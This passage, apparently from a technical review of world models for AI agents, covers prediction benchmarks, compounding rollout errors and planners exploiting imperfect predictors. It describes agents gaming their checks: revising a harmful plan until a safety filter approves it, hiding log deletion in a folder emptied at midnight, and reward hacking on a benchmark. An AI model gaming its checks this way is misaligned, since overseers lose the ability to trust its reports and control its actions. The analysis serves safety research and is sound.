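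The paper's alternative, Structured State Fidelity, compares the facts in both texts. For the household and science environments, a small language model turns each text into a list of facts, and the score is the $F_1$ between the two lists. For the shop, a program reads fields such as product number, price and options, and gives each a weight. After ordinary fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 on household chores, 0.73 in the shop and 0.88 in the science environment. With reinforcement learning and a memory of past transitions, rules and facts that the model often got wrong, the scores rose to 0.89, 0.88 and 0.92.

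Memory helped most in the shop, where product numbers and prices follow no rule, so a model can only get them right from a stored record. A much smaller model rose from 0.46 to 0.64 there when the researchers added memory to its reinforcement learning. Memory accounts for little of the headline 206% improvement, which was Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 0.29 to 0.88 on household chores. Reinforcement learning without memory had already reached 0.85.

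Qwen2.5-7B, which starts at 0.29 here, is the base model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned to 99.9% exact matches in the same environment. The two groups trained it differently and gave it different context, so an accuracy figure for the model means little without the rest of the set-up. Neither measure isolates what the action changed, so a model can get a good deal of credit for facts that were already true before the action.

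AgentWorldBench, which the Qwen Team released with their model in June 2026, is the broadest test so far on real computer systems. Its 2,170 samples come from capable agents working on established tests such as Terminal-Bench and OSWorld-Verified. The model being tested is given the true history up to some point and predicts the system's next reply. GPT-5.2 compares the prediction with the real reply and grades it on the same five qualities that the team used as a reward in training. The score is the average grade, rescaled to a maximum of 100.

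| Model | Tool calls | Search | Terminal | Software engineering | Screens | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld (397B) | 68.2 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 29.3 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before this training | 68.3 | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 54.8 | 54.7 |

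A reply in perfect format with invented contents still earns points, so a score of 58.7 does not mean that 58.7% of the forecasts were right. Absolute scores also depend on the judge. The team tried three judges and chose GPT-5.2, which gave the lowest scores. All three ranked the models very similarly and rated factual accuracy the weakest of the five qualities.

Search is by far the hardest environment to predict, because it returns web pages that change constantly and that no model can reconstruct from the query. Software engineering is among the easiest, because a model that keeps track of the files and commands already in the history can work out much of what a coding tool will return. The newer Claude model predicted search and terminal results better than its predecessor but tool-call results much worse, so general progress in AI doesn't automatically improve prediction.

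World-model training raised the large Qwen model's overall score by 4 points, far less than the gains from fine-tuning in Li and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that the test tasks came from different sources than the training data. This is closer to the situation a company faces when it deploys a predictor on its own systems.

In another experiment, the team ran the reinforcement-learning stage on terminal sessions only. Scores rose by 14 points for terminals, but also by about 12 each for search and software engineering and 5 for tool calls. The team concluded that the model had learned something general about how environments respond. That may be right, but the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and a model could also improve that quickly by learning what kinds of answers the judge scores highly.

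### Effects outside the reply

All of these tests grade a description of a state or a reply, so they miss any effect that appears in neither. Wu and colleagues also tested their small model on web pages, counting a predicted change as correct only if it exactly matched a real change to the page. The model reached an $F_1$ of 65%, up from 50% before reinforcement learning. This test is strict, and a model can't pass it by copying, but it covers only what appears on the page. If clicking "Confirm" also emails every customer, a prediction that leaves out the email can still get full marks.

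Researchers can measure some of these hidden effects in software by running the program and observing more than its output. *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* uses real programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asks models to predict whether a test will pass, what type of error will occur, the program's peak memory use and running time, and which parts of the code will use the most resources. Even the strongest model tested had only modest success. A model might, for example, correctly predict the message a clean-up script prints but miss that the script will use up the server's memory.

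In December 2026, Yu introduced ProWM-Bench, which grades an agent's forecasts about the finished program rather than about the tool's next reply. It tests the agent's work and its forecasts on the same repository tasks. Yu's training method, PreVision, improved both. Local tests cannot fully replace such forecasts because they sometimes disagree with the official tests.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a video world model the first image and the recorded movements of a real robot, then compares the generated video with what the camera recorded. In one example, the robot fails to grasp a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp. The video looks convincing, so someone watching it before the robot moved would have had no reason to stop the robot.

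## How do prediction errors grow over many steps?

One-step accuracy is measured from the true state, but after the first step of a rollout, the world model predicts from a state it produced itself. A model that is right 99% of the time over one step may therefore be nearly as accurate over fifty steps, or it may be useless. The theoretical upper bounds on the error are loose, and measured errors depend heavily on the environment.

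### The simulation lemma

The basic theorem is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves several versions of it. The lemma measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If a delete command works 97% of the time and the model predicts 98%, the distance is 0.01.

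Suppose the model's predicted distribution over next states is within total variation distance $\epsilon$ of the true distribution for every state and action. Let $p_t$ be the true distribution of states after $t$ steps of some policy, $\hat p_t$ the model's distribution under the same policy, and $d_t$ the total variation distance between them. Both start from the same state, so $d_0 = 0$.

To get from $d_t$ to $d_{t+1}$, imagine a mixed process that takes $t$ steps in the real environment and then one step in the model. Compared with the real process, only the final step differs, which adds at most $\epsilon$. Compared with the pure rollout, only the states before the final step differ. Applying the same transition function to two distributions can't push them further apart, so that difference is still at most $d_t$. Together,

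$$d_{t+1} \le \epsilon + d_t, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d_t \le t\epsilon.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward rule itself is known, the forecast of the expected reward at step $t$ is off by at most $d_t$. Over $H$ steps, numbered from 0, the forecast of total reward is off by at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\epsilon = \epsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.45 out of a possible 10 for $H = 10$, and 12.25 out of a possible 50 for $H = 50$. Making the horizon five times longer makes the bound 27 times larger. When a discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, the bound becomes

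$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, t\epsilon = \frac{\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\epsilon$, that is 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost no limit at all.

Lobel and Parr show that the usual proof counts some errors twice. Once a rollout has gone wrong, further errors can't make the worst case any worse. At each step, the two distributions keep at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the probability they shared, so $d_t \le 1-(1-\epsilon)^t$. This lowers the bound for 50 steps from 12.25 to 10.5, and the discounted bound from 99 to about 50. They show that no tighter bound is possible from $\epsilon$ alone by constructing an environment that reaches this one. In that environment, the real system stays in a good state forever, while the model gives it a small chance of dropping into a bad state at every step.

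Even the sharper bound is too loose to be useful for rare harms. Suppose that an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the only copy of the logs. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a one-step forecast could put that chance anywhere from 0 to 1.1%, so a model that assigns the loss zero probability would satisfy the lemma's condition. Over ten steps, the upper limit rises to about 10%. For the lemma to guarantee that a ten-step forecast gives this harm a nonzero probability, $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.0001. An average accuracy score can't establish that $\epsilon$ is this small, because the model may be wrong only in the one case in a thousand where the logs are destroyed.

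### Where the model has to be accurate

The lemma as stated requires a small error in every state, including states that no agent will reach. In *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie (2016) requires only that the error be small on average over the states that the policy visits in the real environment. This is enough because the mixed process always takes its one step in the model from a state that the policy reached there.

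The bound requires the model's error under the policy being evaluated, but the test data usually come from an older policy. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) accounts for this by replacing the measured error $\epsilon_m$ with $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$, where $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' choices of action. If the measured error is 0.01 and the policies differ by 0.05, the bound uses 0.11. A small policy update can therefore make the bound eleven times looser even if the model hasn't changed.

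### Feeding a model its own output

The bound doesn't show how a rollout fails in practice. Talvitie's example is a simple video game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone. When a bullseye is in the middle of its target, the image doesn't show which way it is moving, so the model can't predict its next position. The model can predict everything else perfectly.

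This weakness matters in a rollout, even though the agent can score without hitting a bullseye. The model soon draws a target whose bullseye pixels are arranged in a way that the real game never produces. That image becomes the next input. Nothing in the training data resembles it, so the next prediction is worse, and within a few steps whole targets disappear. This makes the model useless for planning, despite its having the lowest one-step error possible for a model of its type.

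A language model that emulates a terminal can fail in the same way. If it invents a file in a directory listing, it next has to predict what a command does to a file that doesn't exist, in a session unlike any recorded one.

Talvitie's remedy is an earlier idea called Hallucinated Replay, which adds the model's own faulty predictions to the training inputs. The same actions are run in parallel in the model and the real game, and the model learns to predict the game's next state from its own faulty version of the current state. It therefore learns to return to a sensible state after a mistake. This made good play possible in Shooter with moving bullseyes, where ordinary training had failed.

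The method has two weaknesses. In a random environment, it can make a correct model wrong. If a coin lands heads in reality but tails in the rollout, and is then left alone, the model learns that a coin showing tails will turn to heads. Training on long rollouts full of errors can also make the model worse, and the worse model then produces training data with even more errors. When Talvitie used a single model for all steps, performance collapsed as the training rollouts grew longer, even though a perfect model was among those it could learn.

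### Systems that damp errors and systems that amplify them

The environment also affects how errors grow. Suppose that two slightly different states end up at most $L$ times as far apart after the same action, and that each forecast adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, measured here as a distance such as gigabytes or centimetres. The error then follows $e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \epsilon$, which gives

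$$e_H \le \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same growth rate. The error never exceeds $2\epsilon$ when $L = 0.5$, but it can reach about $1{,}160\epsilon$ after 50 steps when $L = 1.1$.

A server can have processes that shrink prediction errors and processes that magnify them. If a program trims the log folder to 300 GB every night, a 5 GB error in the forecast of its size is gone by morning. If a script deletes the originals whenever it finds an archive copy, a wrong forecast about one small archive file leads to a wrong forecast about everything in the folder. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists sharp discontinuities like this one, hidden information and branching futures as reasons long rollouts without fresh observations are fragile.

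In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) measured how errors grow over many steps. They trained neural networks on simple linear systems whose stability they could adjust, on simulated robots, and on data from a small flying robot and a walking one. In stable linear systems, the error soon settled at a constant level. In unstable ones, it grew so fast that they could not compute or plot it. Stability mattered more than anything else they varied. Adding noise made the predictions less accurate but didn't make them diverge faster. Adding state variables didn't make them diverge faster either, when stability was held constant.

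The type of model mattered less, and the best type for one robot was often not the best for another. A flat error curve can mean that the predictions are already about as wrong as they can get. Lambert and colleagues warn that, in most cases, the forecasts were already useless for control by the time their errors leveled off.

### From short rollouts to long ones

For several years, researchers usually limited the growth of prediction errors by keeping rollouts short. In MBPO (model-based policy optimization), Janner and colleagues start many short rollouts from states the agent has visited, instead of a few long ones from the beginning of the task. Dyna is a special case in which each rollout is a single imagined step.

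Their analysis also shows how weak the theory is as a guide. Ignoring terms that don't depend on the rollout length $k$, their bound on the error in forecast reward is proportional to

$$\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon'}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the model's one-step error on the new policy's states. The left-hand term shrinks as the rollout gets longer, because the agent relies less on data from its old policy. The right-hand term grows as model errors accumulate. If one uses the cautious estimate $\epsilon' = \epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$, the best length is always zero, which means not using the model.

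Janner and colleagues then measured how much the model's error grew as the policy changed, and found that with more training data it grew much less than the cautious estimate assumes. When $\epsilon'$ is low enough, the bound favours using the model. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.05$, the best rollout length is zero at $\epsilon' = 0.06$ but about 23 steps at $\epsilon' = 0.04$. In their experiments, MBPO learned faster than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones.

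More recent work has made much longer rollouts useful. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train agents from recorded data with an ensemble of 100 networks. Their system, NEUBAY, stops a rollout when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data, rather than after a fixed number of steps. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the longest quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 steps, and in some of those tasks at least 512.

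NEUBAY also uses layer normalization, which rescales the networks' internal features at every step. This limits how far one step can move the predicted state, so the prediction can drift at most in proportion to the number of steps. Without it, the predicted states in one test grew out of control after about 10 steps. The limit keeps predictions within a plausible range, but they can still be wrong.

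The results depended on long rollouts. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts at a much lower level of disagreement, the average score on 12 simulated walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Shorter rollouts did worse because the agent has to rely on a learned estimate of all future reward at the end of a rollout, and that estimate tends to be too high. The errors that accumulated over a long rollout did less damage than this overestimate. After $H$ steps, the estimate has a weight of $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight is 95% after 5 steps and 13% after 200.

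NEUBAY set records on 7 of 33 datasets but did badly on mazes that a four-legged robot must cross, scoring 28.8 against 64.9 for the best competing model-based method. Ni and colleagues attribute the low score to narrow data and frequent physical contact, which make the world hard to model.

Robot models that forecast in a latent space show similarly mixed results. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (November 2026) replays 100-step action sequences through three world models. Their predictions look about equally good early on, but by step 100 one model's predictions are severely corrupted. With the paper's own model, longer imagined rollouts produced better policies within the range tested, possibly because more of them lasted long enough to reach a success the policy could learn from.

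These results concern training, where a faulty rollout is one of thousands and the agent can discard it. A check before execution depends on the forecast for one particular action. If the rollout for that action stops after 40 steps because the ensemble's members disagree, the check shows only that the model can't forecast the remaining steps.

### Plans made inside a language model

Li and colleagues tested whether long rollouts in text environments stay consistent with the real environment, using the fine-tuned Qwen model that scored well on single steps. Seven agents, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted tasks in the world model instead of the real environment. Li and colleagues then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when they act in the real environment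 from the start.

| Average over seven agents | Real environment | Inside the model | Replayed in reality | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 96% |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 91% |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 92% |
| Online shop (WebShop) | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 67% |

The rollouts do worst in the shop because the model has to make up search results. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%. This gain from one real observation suggests that the model could already simulate how the shop works and lacked only the facts about its stock.

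The ratios also depended on how closely an agent's behaviour resembled the training data, which came from GPT-4o. When the model was trained on 4,000 of GPT-4o's science episodes, the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 49%. Training on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents other than GPT-4o-mini raised it to 81%.

A high ratio is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems. It compares two success rates, but the successes may be on different tasks. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks in reality and 58 in replay, the ratio is 97%, but the two sets could have as few as 18 tasks in common. Some ratios exceed 100%, such as GPT-4.1's 107% on science experiments, so the ratio can't be a measure of how often forecasts are right. Success also depends only on how an episode ends, so two routes to the same goal count as equal even if one deletes a file along the way.

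For a checker, it is more useful to compare the world model's forecast for a plan with the plan's actual result. On the text adventures, every plan that GPT-4o-mini made succeeded inside the world model, but only 69% succeeded in reality. A checker that relied on those forecasts would have approved all of the failures. Forecasts could also be too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 46% of science episodes inside the world model, but 58% of the same action sequences worked in reality.

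In the text adventures, the replays succeeded 92% of the time, even though the model matched the game's reply exactly only 71% of the time. If mismatches were independent and every one ruined the plan, a ten-step plan would succeed with probability $0.706^{10} \approx 3\%$.

Most of the discrepancy probably comes from harmless differences in wording. In one episode, the agent examines a wooden door. The game returns a vague description and the model predicts that the door looks well-built, but the door stays locked in both versions. Even a factual error does no harm if the plan doesn't depend on it. Errors also matter less in these tasks because the instructions in Li and colleagues' example spell out nearly every move, from taking the key out of the trunk to putting the milk on the stove. An agent could follow them successfully even if it predicted the contents of each room poorly.

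Multiplying per-step accuracies is a bad way to predict how a long plan will turn out. The product is too low when mistakes are harmless or the model recovers from them, and too high when one mistake makes the next more likely.

### Ways to limit the growth

The simplest remedy is to replan after each real observation, as PETS, WebDreamer and the agent in *MEMWM* do. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a single 50-step rollout can end up with about 40% of its probability in the wrong place, whereas 50 one-step forecasts from real states are each off by at most 0.01. But replanning can't shorten every forecast. Before deleting something, the agent still needs a 50-step forecast to know whether the deletion will cause trouble 50 steps later.

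Another approach is to predict the distant result directly. A model trained to predict whether a needed file will be missing 50 steps from now makes one prediction, without using its own output as input. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related design, a diffusion model that generates a whole sequence of future states at once. This model handled long horizons much better than one-step models did.

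Direct prediction also has drawbacks. It needs records that extend to the chosen horizon, and its predictions hold only for the kind of behaviour that followed the action in those records. It is also not necessarily more accurate than predicting step by step. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, the direct estimate of future reward was less reliable than the step-by-step rollout, and using the rollout corrected the problem. In tests of guardrails for language-model agents, risk recall still fell at longer horizons.

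Describing actions more coarsely reduces the number of steps to predict. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes hierarchical models whose high-level forecasts cover longer periods with fewer recursive predictions. A clean-up of 300 commands might become three stages: copy the logs, verify the copy, and delete the originals. Even if each stage has an error of 0.05, the sharper bound limits the total error to about 0.14, whereas 300 commands with an error of 0.01 each could reach 0.95. But the summary may omit a detail that decides the outcome, such as a folder that the copy command skipped.

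*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that none of the known remedies eliminates this growth in error. Some harms, though, can be avoided without a long forecast. For example, deleting access records might cause harm only at an audit that is too many steps away for a rollout to reach. If a rule requires those records to be kept for a year, the model only has to predict whether the next command will delete any of them.

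## What happens when a planner searches for plans its predictor approves of?

Researchers usually measure a predictor's accuracy on recorded actions that were not chosen for their predicted results. A planner, however, compares the predicted results of plans and keeps the best, so it may select a plan because the plan is good or because the predictor overestimates it. Model exploitation is the selection of plans that score well because the predictor is wrong about them. Any search for high scores will do this, even without an intent to deceive.

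Suppose a predictor is right about 999 of every 1,000 ways to clean up the server's disk but wrongly rates the remaining one as the best. A planner will choose such an overrated plan whenever it finds one. Its chance of finding one is 0.5% if it considers five plans at random and 63% if it considers 1,000, even though the predictor is 99.9% accurate on ordinary plans in both cases.

### The optimizer's curse

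Small errors have a similar effect, which Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described for decision analysis in general. Let $V_i$ be the true value of plan $i$ and $\hat V_i = V_i + e_i$ the predicted value, where the error $e_i$ averages zero. Suppose that $N$ plans are equally good and that their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner then picks the plan with the largest error. For two plans, that error is

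$$\max(e_1, e_2) = \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} + \frac{|e_1 - e_2|}{2}.$$

The left-hand part averages zero. The difference $e_1 - e_2$ is normal with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times that. The predictor therefore overrates the winner by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56\sigma$ on average. This average error rises to $1.54\sigma$ for 10 plans and $2.51\sigma$ for 100. If forecasts of freed space have a standard error of 20 GB, the best-looking of 100 equal clean-ups will on average free about 50 GB less than forecast.

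The curse is milder when some plans really are better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options. The winner's value falls short of its forecast by $0.85\sigma$ if all three are equally good, by $0.54\sigma$ if their true values are $\sigma$ apart, and by $0.21\sigma$ if they are $2\sigma$ apart. The chance of picking the best option in these cases is 33%, 73% and 92% respectively. Choosing among a few candidates is therefore usually worthwhile, even though the winner's forecast is too favourable. The bias is more harmful when a safety filter compares that forecast with a fixed threshold, because the winner's predicted risk is likely to be too low.

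Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates by Bayesian methods. If the true values of plans vary around an average $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and both distributions are normal, the corrected estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\hat V_i - m).$$

With $\tau = \sigma$, a plan predicted to free 100 GB more than average should count as freeing 50 GB more. This correction removes the bias however many plans the planner compares, but it requires knowing $\sigma$. A single value of $\sigma$ will be too small for unusual plans if the predictor is less accurate about them.

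### Revising until approved

A planner can keep revising one plan until it passes, instead of choosing among candidates. SafePred does this when no candidate is safe enough, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a class of predictors that send actions back for revision. Repeated revision is a search for a plan that the predictor accepts, even though each rejection looks like caution.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful plans, and every way of freeing enough space is harmful because no archive exists. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the planner gets a harmful plan approved within 10 attempts 40% of the time, and within 20 attempts 64% of the time. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agent redraws its action up to 100 times. Under the same assumptions, it would get past a critic that misses only 1% of dangerous actions 63% of the time.

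In practice, attempts are not independent. A predictor that takes into account why the logs matter may reject every version of the deletion, in which case more attempts don't help the planner. The explanation given with a rejection can lead the planner to a safer plan or to one whose harm is harder to predict. After the objection "this deletes access records", the planner might propose archiving the logs, which solves the problem. It might instead propose moving them to a temporary folder that the server empties at midnight, which still deletes the logs but requires the predictor to look further ahead to detect this.

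The final approval looks the same in both cases, so a controller should keep the earlier objections. It can also query the predictor about where the access records will be the next day, and send the task to a person after two or three rejections.

### Training against the predictor

Choosing or revising plans does not change the planner, but training does, because a predicted success makes similar behaviour more likely in future. If the predictor wrongly predicts success during training, the planner can therefore learn to cause that error every time.

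In their 2018 paper *World Models*, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the agent has to survive for up to 2,100 time steps. They recorded 10,000 games played at random, trained a world model on them, and trained a small controller entirely inside that model. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the world model's hidden state, which made such tricks easier to find.

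Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its predictions vary. A trick that depends on one exact response from the model fails more often when the response varies.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
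| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with the highest scores in the model had the lowest scores in the real game, below the 210 steps of an agent that acted at random. At a temperature of 0.10, however, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so that result reflects a faulty model more than an effective search. Ha and Schmidhuber also could not tell from the scores in the model how much randomness was best, so they had to test each controller in the real game.

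*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that alternates between collecting real data, fitting a model, and improving the policy inside that model. When the model was a single network, predicted performance on a simulated swimming robot rose within each round of policy training while real performance fell. Stopping when the model predicted no further improvement was not enough, because the predictions used to evaluate the policy contained the same errors as those used to train it.

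Their remedy was to use an ensemble of networks. At each imagined step, a randomly chosen network predicted the next state, so the policy couldn't rely on any one network's errors. Training continued only while at least about 70% of the networks predicted that the policy was improving. Performance rose as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20. Using the average or median of the predictions did not prevent the problem.

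### Can a better model prevent it?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal answer. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected total in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$\hat J(\pi) > \hat J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') > J(\pi).$$

The paper proves that such a pair exists for nearly every imperfect model when the planner can adjust its action probabilities by any amount. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies in their true order, and cases in which every policy has the same value in the model or in reality. Limiting the planner to nearly optimal policies doesn't rule out such pairs. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

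The theorem shows that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but the difference may be tiny and a planner may never find it. The paper therefore also asks when the model and reality can disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's one-step error is at most $\delta$ in total variation distance, no such disagreement is possible as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

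The left-hand side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the horizon can be at most 11 steps. A horizon of 100 steps would require a worst-case error of about 0.0001.

### Agents trained against language models

Language models that act as environments have similar weaknesses. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a controlled test in which agents learned customer service with real tools and a real database, while the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. A simulated customer is a world model in the sense that it predicts how a person would reply to the agent. One agent trained with the customer model's temperature set to 0.1, and another with it set to 1.0.

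The agent with the more predictable customer earned higher rewards in training. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, though its score with the original simulated customer did not fall. The agent trained at the higher temperature had no such drop with either customer and eventually overtook the other agent, much as randomness had helped in Doom. The test shows that the first agent had adapted to the habits of one model, but it doesn't show how either agent would do with people, because GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer.

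Simulators can also be too favourable even when the agent isn't exploiting them. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that, in one experiment, agents' success dropped sharply when a model trained on 384,000 real conversations replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, because GPT-4o had been too cooperative. The survey also describes a recurring failure called "hallucination drift", in which an agent explores situations that the simulator never saw in training and the simulator's replies stop resembling any real environment. For web agents, *DynaWeb* (2026) found that training worked best with imagined sessions of about four to five steps, because made-up details accumulated in longer ones.

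Indirect evidence suggests that training exerts more optimization pressure than choosing among a few candidates. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models on identical tasks that agents could cheat on. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had undergone reinforcement learning, exploited the scoring much more often than DeepSeek-V3. However, these tasks test whether agents exploit loopholes in evaluation, not errors in a world model.

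Other experiments show that training in an imperfect model can still improve an agent's performance in reality. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites a test on OfficeBench, an office-software benchmark, in which reinforcement learning in a simulated environment produced better agents than training in the real one, possibly because the simulated replies were more consistent. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) trained robot policies inside seven learned world models, with three ways of calculating reward. In a conventional simulator, every combination of model and reward method produced a policy that outperformed the starting one, although training directly in that simulator worked better still. On a real robot, policies trained in two of the models completed 25% and 30% of the stages of a bottle-lifting task, compared with 10% before training.

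*WoVR+* (2026) compared success rates in a learned model and on a real robot for six combinations of task and policy, and found a correlation of 0.97. Those policies had not yet trained against the model, so the result concerns ordinary behaviour. A second experiment did involve selection, training a policy to imitate only the 480 of 512 imagined attempts that succeeded in the model. Success rose from 71% to 91% when each attempt began from a fixed arrangement, but only from 73% to 77% when the arrangement varied.

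The two sets of results are compatible. In *LOGIGEN*, the agent improved for hundreds of steps before it got worse, so an experiment that stopped early would have found only a benefit. Regular tests in the real environment can show when to stop, but the score in the model can't, because it keeps rising.

### Penalizing uncertainty

When an agent learns only from records, it can't use new experience to correct the model during training. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, instead make the model pessimistic by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

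$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model may be about action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Disagreement within an ensemble is a common choice for $u$. In the earlier example, the log deletion and the snapshot command had the same average forecast of 300 GB but disagreements of 1.4 GB and 194 GB. With $\lambda = 1$ and a reward equal to the space freed, the log deletion scores 298.6 and the snapshot command only 106.

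MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, ends the imagined episode when uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Yu and colleagues prefer a gradual penalty because it lets an agent take a few uncertain steps and return to states where uncertainty is low. On a server, a hard stop is safer because an uncertain step could permanently delete data.

If $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action, and $\lambda$ is large enough, then every policy's real return is at least as high as its penalized return in the model. A planner that maximizes the penalized return therefore maximizes a lower bound on its real return. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is large enough, which is 99 for $\gamma = 0.99$. With that value, the penalty for a possible error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from a step's reward, which is at most 1.

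In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate the error from the variance that their networks predict, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. Penalties can still help. *HaWMPO* (2026), which penalizes imagined robot episodes that look unreliable, reached an average success rate of 63.7% on simulated tasks, compared with 56.8% for a world-model method called WMPO and 48.7% for the original policy. The best penalty strength differed between groups of tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same idea to real robots.

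### When pessimism fails

If these penalties work by correcting for model errors, they should be unnecessary with a perfect model. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics of simulated robots. The penalty became zero, and scores fell by more than 80% on five of nine datasets. On one dataset for a hopping robot, the score fell from 112.6 to 6.1.

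The short rollouts caused the problem. Training starts each rollout from a recorded state and stops after $k$ steps, so the agent can reach some states only at step $k$. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. The agent never tries an action from them, so nothing corrects their estimated values. Training still uses those estimates to update the values of earlier states, and the search for high values favours overestimates. In a small test environment with perfect dynamics, correcting the values of only 0.4% of the states the agent visited solved the problem.

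Model exploitation could not explain the same failure on the robot benchmark. Rewards in the learned model stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones, while the exploding value estimates would have required rewards of around 100 million. The uncertainty penalty probably helped mostly by accident, because uncertainty also tends to be high in edge-of-reach states. Sims and colleagues instead train several value networks and use the lowest estimate. This method scored 107.2 on the hopping robot with perfect dynamics. They note that learned models for this benchmark are unusually accurate, and that model exploitation and the edge-of-reach problem may occur together elsewhere. A checker that forecasts ten steps and relies on a learned value after that can have the same fault, even if all ten steps are right.

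Penalties based on disagreement also miss any error that the whole ensemble shares. The networks of Kurutach and colleagues learned from the same data and differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples. If the records leave out a harm, such as a failed audit, the penalty for it will therefore be close to zero. A planner that avoids disagreement can still choose plans that rely on these shared errors, and further search against the same ensemble will favour such plans. Adding a record of a failed audit to the training data might help, but adding a sixth network trained on the same records would not.

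## Can a model trained on records of past behaviour predict the effect of a new action?

Records can mislead a predictor even when they are plentiful and accurate. They show what happened after people chose an action, and people usually have a reason for their choice. If that reason also affects the result and the records leave it out, the predictor attributes the reason's effects to the action, a problem known as confounding.

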